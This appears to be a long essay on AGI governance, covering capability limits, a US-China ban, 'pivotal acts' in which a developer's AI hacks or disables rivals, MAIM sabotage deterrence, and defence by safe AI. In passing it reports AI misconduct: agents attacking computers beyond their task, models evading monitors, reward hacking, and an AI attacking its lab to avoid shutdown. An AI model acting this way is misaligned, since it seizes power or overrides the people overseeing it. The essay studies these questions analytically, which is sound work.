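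On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of capability until people can better understand and monitor AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) explains that the main measure would be perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text.

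Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, and raise that limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI can surpass people, but didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, which made it less competitive. It argues that without shared standards, a company that slows down can't know whether its rivals are doing the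 same. Verification has to solve this problem in an assurance game, but the proposal doesn't yet include any verification.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and published Anthropic's own figures. But he argued that perplexity, or the closely related measure called pretraining loss, reflects only the first stage of training. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

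| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores or other unintended goals.

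Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would take account of more efficient pretraining. But outsiders can estimate compute from chips and electricity, whereas they need access to a model to measure its loss. Mowshowitz adds that loss is hard to compare across developers, because they divide text into pieces differently and use different data.

Kaplan would prefer a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, checks on whether they can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies. These would reveal more about the danger, but by the time a finished model can be tested, someone could already steal it.

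Amodei wants the government to enforce limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes his proposals for a US law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Public agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and, according to Diario TI, could also block training or release.

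None of these measures yet meets all three requirements:

| Measure | Whom it covers | How it detects violations | What stops a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a prohibition | Everyone, if governments adopt it | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| White House accord | Companies that signed | Outside auditors | Nothing, since it is voluntary |
| OpenAI's common limits | Developers that agree | Not specified | Not specified |
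| Amodei's proposed law | Developers subject to US law | Tests and assessors inside companies | Power to block training or release |

Amodei's proposal comes closest to a global ban in its detection and enforcement, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. OpenAI's limits could in principle apply in any country, but they have no means of enforcement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is asking for a halt.

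A ban would need an agreement between the United States and China, and their known steps towards one have been small. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that use of AI and includes no inspections, penalties or limits on training. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but the proposal doesn't commit China to a ban.

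American policy also makes a joint halt less likely. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so they should make that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones over the past year, yet many Americans still believe China is catching up or could win. Qian concludes that the problem is partly psychological and that no lead may ever feel safe.

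Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both stop while the United States is still ahead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that losing the American lead is a drawback. They argue that American leaders would accept this if they understood that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The lead is also a reason to negotiate soon, because it gives the United States more to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint.

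## A pivotal act: using AI to stop every other developer

In a pivotal act, the first developer with a powerful enough AI would use it to leave everyone else unable to build dangerous AGI for a long time. Unlike a global ban, which would need at least the United States and China to agree, this would not need anyone else's agreement.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky introduced the term, defining pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the online essay *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term caught on after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and most of the people who took it up had never read the definition. The definition is strict because researchers are tempted to call any useful work pivotal. Raising the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 per cent would be well worth doing, but it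 wouldn't count as a pivotal act.

Here, a "pivotal act" means an act that takes away everyone else's ability to build dangerous AGI, as it usually does in arguments about rival developers. The term can also cover acts that stop nobody. In one example, an AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers that run them 10,000 times as fast as normal. If a rival were six months behind, each researcher would have 5,000 years to work out how to make AGI safe before the rival caught up.

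In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes such plans, describes several forms they could take. A developer might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots to destroy their chips. It might generate media campaigns to get its competitors shut down by law. Or it might demonstrate a powerful weapon and threaten to use it.

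A large lead is not a pivotal act, because other developers can keep working. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a possible future in which competitors soon catch up with the developer of the first AGI and not much happens. Military victory isn't enough either, since a country could defeat its main rival and still face developers in neutral countries or at home.

### Why melting every chip would not be enough

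The wiki entry *Pivotal act* quotes the standard example from a 2021 discussion of building self-replicating nanosystems (microscopic machines) and using them only to melt all GPUs. Yudkowsky says he doesn't recommend this. He expects every real option to be politically unacceptable, so he uses an example that he can disown and that needs slightly more power than a real option would.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion of Critch's essay that melting the world's GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented people from making new ones. The factories, designs and engineers would survive. Suppose the number of AI chips in the world had been doubling every year. If the factories kept expanding at the same pace, they would replace every lost chip within a year. A developer wouldn't have to wait that long, since 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26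 operations in about four months.

Destroying the chip factories as well would cause a much longer delay. Scher and colleagues thought that a state without chips or chipmaking equipment might need a decade or more to build them. But governments that had just lost their computers to an attack would have an unusually strong reason to hurry.

Wentworth suggested machines that would keep destroying GPUs and be very hard to eradicate. Another participant expected people to get round this by designing chips that the machines didn't recognise as GPUs. Elsewhere, a defender of the example replied that building AGI from other kinds of processor would be slow and expensive, which might be good enough. In any case, somebody or some machine would have to keep enforcing the result for years after the first strike.

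### Yudkowsky's case that someone must do it

Yudkowsky argues that if the first developer builds AGI safely and does nothing more, somebody else will soon build an unsafe one. He concludes that the first developer has to use its AI to stop the others.

He then argues that no weak AI could do this. The other developers are about as capable as the first and will resist. If people could work out how to stop them, they could do it today without AI. The first developer must therefore rely on a system that can do things its makers could not have worked out, and such a system isn't weak enough for its weakness alone to make it safe. An AI that improved public debate might be harmless, but it wouldn't stop a rival from finishing its own AGI six months later.

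This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that a harmless AI could stop every other developer by itself. It is less convincing as proof that one developer must use force. Governments may be failing to stop AGI today because they don't believe in the danger or can't check on one another, and AI might help with either problem without outwitting anybody. One participant in another discussion thought that slowing rivals down might require so little of the AI that people could follow most of what it was doing. Slowing rivals would lengthen the developer's lead, but the developer would have to keep doing it.

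A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to searching for a pivotal act at all, because they think it replaces the messy problem of reducing AI risk with a tidy but harder one. The commenter challenges readers to name any pivotal acts, or even pivotal events, from the past three billion years. If there have been very few, it would be unwise to count on producing one deliberately.

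### What has to go right

For the plan to work, a careful developer has to build AGI first. Its system has to be aligned well enough for this one task and strong enough to stop everyone else. The developer has to be willing to use it, and has to finish before a rival catches up. If each of these five conditions has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is about 17 per cent.

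The first condition depends partly on luck. If five developers are equally likely to finish first and only one is careful, there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the others will finish first. A government could also take over a careful company's project shortly before it finished.

The system would not have to share human values fully. Yudkowsky says he would accept one that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that developers are on course to meet even that standard. They would have to train the system on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous one. They could not practise destroying the world's GPUs, for example, because people would notice the first attempt. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, a small example of what could go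 wrong with a system whose task was to attack computers.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the first AGIs will probably obey the people in charge of them but be too weak to carry out a clean pivotal act. If AI improves gradually, an early AGI won't be able to build machines that melt chips. It would have to break into existing projects' software, and its owners would then need an elaborate monitoring system to prevent new ones, and either step could fail.

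It is also doubtful that a developer would be willing to carry out a pivotal act. Critch wrote in 2022 that none of the successful AI companies seemed to favour one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online essay, points out that a company has to obey the law, so an AI that follows its orders would have to as well. A "good" AI might therefore not be allowed to stop a bad one. Herd adds that taking over the world is "not for the faint of heart", and that the people in charge might refuse even after their AI had explained the consequences of refusing. A government would be more likely to go ahead, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a war.

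Finally, the developer has to finish before rivals catch up, which may take only a few months. Testing makes the system safer to use, but it uses up some of that time, as would waiting for a stronger system.

Even if all five conditions held, the conditional step would still be true. An AGI strong enough to stop every other developer could also cause a global catastrophe if its safeguards failed. The first developer has therefore already built a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively keep it safe. A pivotal act can only stop later developers from building dangerous AGI, so the world's survival still depends on how safe the first one is.

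### When an attempt would be worth the risk

Herd's greatest worry about a weak attempt is that it could escalate to nuclear war. A state whose most important computers were under attack might retaliate before learning that the attacker meant well.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the system carries out its orders without causing a catastrophe with probability a, and the act then succeeds with probability b. If the act fails, it starts a catastrophic war with probability c. Otherwise the world is back where it was, with a chance r of surviving whatever later developers build. If a successful act removes the danger completely, the chance of surviving an attempt is

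a × (b + (1 − b)(1 − c)r)

and the chance of surviving without one is r. If c is 20 per cent, an attempt is better only when r is below these values:

| Chance that the system is safe | Act succeeds 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 31% | 47% |
| 80% | 19% | 59% | 77% |
| 95% | 30% | 77% | 93% |

Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that humanity is almost certainly doomed without a pivotal act should accept a very risky attempt. But if Herd is right that early AGIs are too weak, the 10 per cent column may apply. In that case, even a developer 95 per cent sure of its system should attempt the act only if humanity's chance of surviving without it is below 30 per cent.

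The developer would also rely on its own estimates. Suppose r is 40 per cent and the act would succeed half the time. A developer that was 80 per cent sure that its system was safe would go ahead. If the system had only a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the attempt would lower the chance of survival from 40 to 33 per cent. When several developers could each attempt a pivotal act, the most confident is the most likely to try, so the unilateralist's curse applies too.

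One of Herd's readers argued that his position was contradictory. Herd expects that if many people have AGIs, whoever attacks first will win. The reader objected that a first strike that worked could serve as the pivotal act, and that one that couldn't keep new AGIs from appearing wouldn't win the attacker much. The reply was that an act can be possible and still be very difficult and bloody. People might put it off until it was bloodier still, and the worst person with an AGI might carry it out instead of the best.

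Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* examines the assumption that attack is easier than defence. If defence is at least as easy, it makes as much sense to build defences as to strike first. But even if people could defend against one kind of weapon, such as hostile nanotechnology, defence might still be harder overall, because an unaligned superintelligence would choose some other kind.

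### Critch's case against planning one

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will cause it. But he denies that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that long before AGI, a company will probably develop AI with other surprising abilities, and can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

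His main objection is that planning a pivotal act does harm even if the act never happens. Other institutions won't want to work with a company that intends to attack its competitors. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody can stop them. Former employees will tell rivals about the plan, and those rivals will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to finish first. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people willing to break into other companies for the greater good, since they might do the same to their employer.

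Wentworth replied that the world has plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations for gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. It still hasn't banned the research, even though everyone understands what a plague is and no huge industry defends the work. He thought a pivotal act would be far easier for one group acting alone than for governments acting together. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act separately from the preparation it would require. Wentworth answered that, even allowing for how others would react, aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude.

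Which of them is right depends heavily on the world's chances without the plan. Suppose a developer has a one in four chance of finishing first, its system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the act would succeed half the time, with the same risk of war as before. If the world's chance without the plan were 50 per cent, and planning did no harm in itself, the plan would raise it to 51.5 per cent. If the plan frightened rivals into cutting more corners, so that the world's chance without the act fell to 40 per cent, the overall chance would be only 43 per cent. But if the world's chance were only 5 per cent to begin with, and fear of the plan lowered it to 4, the plan would still raise the overall chance to 13 per cent.

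Wentworth gave no evidence for his estimate, and another participant doubted that acting alone was easier, because every government would treat the developer as an enemy and try to rebuild its own chips. To prevent this, the developer would need an AI that could defeat the world's armed forces, and would then have to replace the governments or win them over. Making such an AI safe might be almost as hard as solving alignment completely. Wentworth thought propaganda might succeed without provoking governments. In a later comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, he admitted that he had been somewhat too pessimistic about regulation, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI.

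Critch doesn't object to destroying hardware in an emergency. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers without explosives, for use against an AI that has escaped or a country that is building AGI irresponsibly. But he doesn't think AI companies should be the ones to do it. He would rather reach what he calls a pivotal outcome, in which many companies and governments each carry out part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI.

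Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing leaders who opposed it. Other readers asked what would happen if a false alarm set off a device in another country. One argued that a rogue AI could probably hack any system complex enough to recognise it.

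These are fair questions, but most apply at least as strongly to a pivotal act, which also needs lasting enforcement. Under Critch's plan, governments would at least have to answer them in advance, as Scher and colleagues tried to do in their draft treaty. Critch admits that getting so many institutions to cooperate would be very difficult, and claims only that it would be safer and more practical than leaving everything to one company.

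### Who would have the right to do it

A pivotal act would also let a handful of people take enormous power that nobody had granted them. Nate Soares of MIRI takes this objection seriously and would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, though he doubts that a committee would do it well. Since no such collaboration exists, he argues, the job falls to whoever can prevent a catastrophe.

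Soares agrees that a small group shouldn't decide how the future goes. He thinks the group should end the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. In his view, it would be a tragedy if any modern society fixed its values permanently, just as it would have been if the Romans had. He is fairly confident the group would do as he suggests, because anyone who managed to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sensible, and because the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying not to impose their own values.

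But these researchers may not be the ones giving the orders. Herd expects the first AGIs to obey whoever runs the project, and thinks such people tend to like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Soares's confidence in researchers is little reason to trust a company's owners or a president. Even a well-meaning group couldn't give up its power at once, because someone would have to control the enforcers for as long as others had to be kept from building AGI, perhaps twenty years.

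Outsiders would have no way to know whether the developer would keep its promises. One critic wrote in an online discussion that a pivotal act is a weapon, and that people don't like having weapons pointed at them even when the owner says it is for their own good. This objection would be weaker if everyone were otherwise certain to die, since few people would then insist on a vote first. But the developer would decide whether death was otherwise certain, and it would gain more than anyone from deciding that it was.

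Herd hopes for something between a pivotal act and a ban. He thinks the first people to deal with a superhuman AGI may finally grasp the danger, declare a worldwide halt and enforce it with their AGI, using as little force as possible. They would share the benefits widely to win over other governments. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, he argues that governments will probably pursue AGI and want to keep others from having it, though they may not act in time. A state that enforced such a halt would have more legitimacy than a company, at least with its own citizens, but its rivals would have even more reason to fear it.

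### What the AI of late 2026 changes

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened test network without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution: the network was small, nobody was defending it, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than the testers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

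Stopping every developer for years would be far harder. An attacker would have to break into every serious project at about the same time, including secret ones and any that governments kept off the internet, and destroy their backups. The developers would still have their researchers and most of their chips, so many could probably start again within months. Today's models are much closer to being able to start such an attack than to making its effects last.

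Faster research might give one developer a more decisive advantage. If AI is now advancing about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated after its work at Anthropic, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to. With the same lead in months, a developer's system would be further ahead of its rivals', but the developer would have no more time to test it.

Others may also get the same hacking abilities quickly. In AISI's 2025 tests of hacking ability, models anyone can download trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put the gap at about four months in 2026. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI thinks downloadable models may match the newest abilities in 2027. If a developer tried to disable its rivals by hacking then, they might be using similar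 models to look for the same weaknesses and fix them.

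## Threats of sabotage, and safe AI as a defence

A state that could not permanently stop all its rivals might still be able to sabotage their projects one at a time. If all the leading states expected this of one another, they might hold back from building dangerous AGI even if they had no treaty and none of them had won the race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such a standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to dominate the world through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

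Rivals might sabotage an AGI project for fear that it would succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy, or that its owner would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They could start by secretly corrupting training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up threatening one another in this way by default.

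If the threat of sabotage alone is enough to deter states, several can build dangerous AGI but none does, which defeats the conditional step. If states have to carry out the threat and destroy a rival's chips, the rival can no longer build AGI, so the first premise fails instead.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. It gives a 60 per cent chance that China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Together, these odds give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. They are one researcher's guesses, and a six-month delay would be short if making AI safe takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think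 it could.

### Seeing the project

States can't deter a project they don't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but that these counts poorly indicate how close a rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm may matter as much and leave no physical sign. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

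A state could also see a threat where there was none. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might mistake this for a secret attempt at superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of being close to a breakthrough in any given year. If spies would raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when the rival was close and 5 per cent of the years when it was not, nearly three-quarters of their alarms would be false.

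Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or power stations, but that would be close to blackmail.

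### Drawing the line

A rival also has to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, because they could quickly build much more capable successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give other states time to intervene. MIRI thinks it could happen too fast for anyone to react.

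Developers may also approach the line gradually. The doubling in the pace of AI progress that METR estimated is a big change, but no state could name the day it happened or call it full automation. A state that increased the share of research done by AI by a few percentage points every month might never give its rivals a clear reason to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence often works without an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold. Small acts of sabotage could also warn a state that it was going too far. This answers the demand for precision well, but a more serious problem remains. A fleet of AIs that can do all of a laboratory's research without people is probably already an AGI, and perhaps a dangerous one. Sabotage at that point might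 prevent a superintelligence, but the conditional step would already have come true.

States would have to draw the line earlier to defeat the conditional step. MIRI suggests drawing it at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. But states would then be threatening to bomb one another over facilities that also run chatbots and search engines.

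### Whether sabotage would work

AI projects are currently vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Stopping a project is harder than damaging it. If saboteurs corrupted a training run, the developer could go back to an earlier saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of those it could have. MIRI's writer had yet to see anyone halt development in war games where teams representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects.

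Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Delaney mentions the drastic option of setting off a few nuclear explosions high above the United States. This would be an act of nuclear war, but it could disable electronics across the country and set AI back by years.

If sabotage mostly causes delay, it may not deter a state that expects to gain a great deal. Suppose holding back is worth 0 to a state, winning is worth G, and an attack that stops its project costs it L. If attacks succeed with probability s, racing is worth

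(1 − s)G − sL

and the state holds back only if s is above G/(G + L). If winning is worth 10 times as much as the lost investment, attacks have to succeed more than 91 per cent of the time. If it is worth 100 times as much, they have to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Rivals could lower the threshold to 50 per cent by threatening a punishment as bad as winning is good, but for a prize like world domination, that means threatening something close to all-out war.

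Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a similar objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its rivals would learn of its intentions. They may be right, but somebody would still build AGI if the race were only slowed.

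### Escalation

States can also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, cite a 2018 American policy document that said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could encourage this conclusion by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and keeping rivals uncertain about its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear rules.

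Protecting the data centres could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. A state worried about its rival's progress would then have no mild way to signal its concern. To avoid this, supporters of MAIM might want developers to build data centres far from cities and leave them somewhat open to attack. Delaney's list of policies for MAIM supporters includes not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity. But a project that a rival state can sabotage is also easier to steal from, and theft would increase the number of developers able to build AGI.

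Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's every move and might attack over a misunderstanding. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by convincing the other that he won't swerve, so both have a reason to seem reckless.

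Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM. They want states to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and how it would begin, so that a crisis is less likely to escalate. They also expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections and eventually to agreements that states can enforce. If it does, MAIM will have led to a treaty, and states will face all the difficulties of enforcing one.

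### Whom the threat would restrain

A company has no missiles or territory to protect, so a threat of sabotage affects it mainly through its government, which would have to order its companies to stop, as it would under a ban. MIRI suggests the government might instead let them continue, for fear that any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning. A company's owners could lose their data centres in an attack, but they would expect their country's armed forces to defend them.

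A project is unlikely to be sabotaged while it stays hidden. MAIM also gives developers a new reason to hide their projects, by scattering their chips or moving them underground. Delaney thinks MAIM's chances of lasting for years depend mainly on verification, because a state that can't check on its rival will be tempted to break out first.

MAIM has an advantage over a ban when a state thinks its own project is harmless. A ban is hard to agree on unless both sides believe in the danger, but a state can worry that someone will bomb its AI even if it doesn't think the AI is dangerous. It must, however, realise how the project looks to others. A government that sees its AI as a defence of freedom or a cure for cancer may not expect an attack, and may regard one as unprovoked aggression.

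There is little sign so far that the threat has restrained the United States. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that an executive order in November 2025 compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project, eight months after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had warned that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. In September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". China may not be frightened enough to make the threat. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, by most accounts, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and didn't expect a sudden, decisive disadvantage.

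Some of the RAND critics would rather remove the threat. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects and disperses its own and prepares society for AI-related attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which they say is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. These proposals might prevent a war, but they would leave developers freer to build AGI, so they make sense as a response to catastrophe only if the world can withstand what the developers build.

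### Safe AGI as a defence

Suppose safe AGI is already widespread when a reckless developer builds a dangerous one. The safe systems might find the weaknesses the dangerous one would exploit, spot its attacks and help people shut it down. The developer would still have built a system capable of destroying an undefended world, so the conditional step would be true, but the next premise, that catastrophe probably follows, would fail.

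Prevention has to work on every developer, whereas a good product can spread because people want it. If one company builds an AGI that serves only the company and another sells one that serves its customers, people will buy the second. On this view, making sure that somebody builds a good AGI is more reliable than trying to stop everyone from building a bad one. The argument is strongest against the fear that AGI will serve only its owners, and weaker against an AGI that has escaped its owner's control, because that AGI can do harm even if nobody buys it.

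There is also a historical argument for relying on defence. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. Reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of people killed in war each year varied enormously but showed almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons. This is possibly because attackers need defences too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers out. A technology that makes attack easier may therefore barely change the balance between rivals.

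These figures don't measure the balance between attack and defence very well. War deaths may depend more on how much suffering people will accept before they give up, and people put valuable things online only once they think they can protect them. In cryptography, the balance did change, and the change happened to favour defenders. Allied codebreakers could read messages from Germany's Enigma machines, but for decades anyone has been able to download encryption that governments struggle to break.

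The long-term average is also the wrong measure. War deaths have swung between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. A hundredfold rise lasting a few years barely shows in a six-century trend, but a rise large enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no history could include one.

### What attackers can do that defenders can't

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, published a study of the problem by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin in July 2025. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* compares attack and defence in several areas:

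| Area | Balance in 2025 | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Designing new germs quickly | Detecting outbreaks and designing vaccines quickly |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Checking software and repairing flaws automatically |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Producing propaganda on a large scale | Checking claims and exposing manipulation |
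| Physical infrastructure | Depends on the case | Inventing new weapons | Better surveillance and faster responses |

Barten and Martin call these estimates speculative, and they used AI to help write the study, which predates the models that broke into AISI's hardened test network in 2026. Still, the study gives reasons for the pattern. The clearest is that a defensive AI whose owners obey the law can't break into computers, steal money or blackmail people as a hostile AI can, though the defensive AI may have more money and the help of the authorities.

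How much a defensive AI is allowed to do depends on who runs it. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but do little elsewhere. An AI police force could usually act only after a system had broken the law, and only in its own country. An army or secret service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. If a developer has lost control of its AI, it will probably welcome help. A developer that thinks its AI is harmless, or wants it to take over, will refuse help, and the defenders may have to wait until a crime has been committed.

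Anyone defending against dangerous AI first has to know what they are facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer catches what another misses. If three independent layers each stop 80 per cent of attacks, only 0.8 per cent get through. But if an attacker needs to succeed in only one area, strong defences in the others don't help. If the defences in each of five areas had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance of at least one breach would be 23 per cent.

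If each attack had a 0.8 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attacks would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one success. Defence therefore has the same problem as restraint, because every attack has to fail, just as every developer has to hold back. The layers of defence also might not be independent, since an AI good enough at deception to fool one monitoring system could well fool the rest.

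People also have to defend billions of human bodies, which need food, clean water and protection from disease, while a hostile AI could release a deadly germ without being infected itself. The AI would still need people to run power stations and repair computers, unless machines could do those jobs, so it might have a reason to hold back for a while.

### Who moves first

Defenders need safe AGI to be common before anyone uses dangerous AGI, and the most reckless developer has the least reason to wait. Barten and Martin describe an AI that attacks from inside the laboratory, before its release, because it expects its developers to shut it down. Such an AI might attack even with a small chance of success. It might also be too weak to win, in which case the failed attack would warn the world.

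Defences take time to install as well as invent. Suppose a careful developer's AI finds thousands of flaws in hospital and power-station software, but the software's owners need a year to fix them. If other developers can match that AI within four months, attackers have eight months to find the same flaws. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. If that is even roughly right, much of the software people rely on will still have its current flaws by then.

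Safe systems would also have to remain about as capable as the dangerous one. If AGIs can rapidly improve themselves, a developer that takes fewer precautions could pull far ahead, and a thousand weaker AGIs might not stop it. Commenting on Barten and Martin's study, Seth Herd predicted that the defences it describes would add months or years of safety but wouldn't hold against an AI that could plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. Even a few years could be valuable if people used them to find a more lasting solution.

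A world full of safe AGIs would be much better protected than today's against a slightly dangerous system that appeared late, but safe AGIs might offer little protection against a very capable dangerous system that appeared before them.

### When safety is cheap enough for everyone

Even a reckless developer might use a safety method that required almost no sacrifice. If every developer used one, they would still be building systems that would be dangerous without safeguards, but those systems would have them. As with defence, the conditional step would be true, but catastrophe need not follow.

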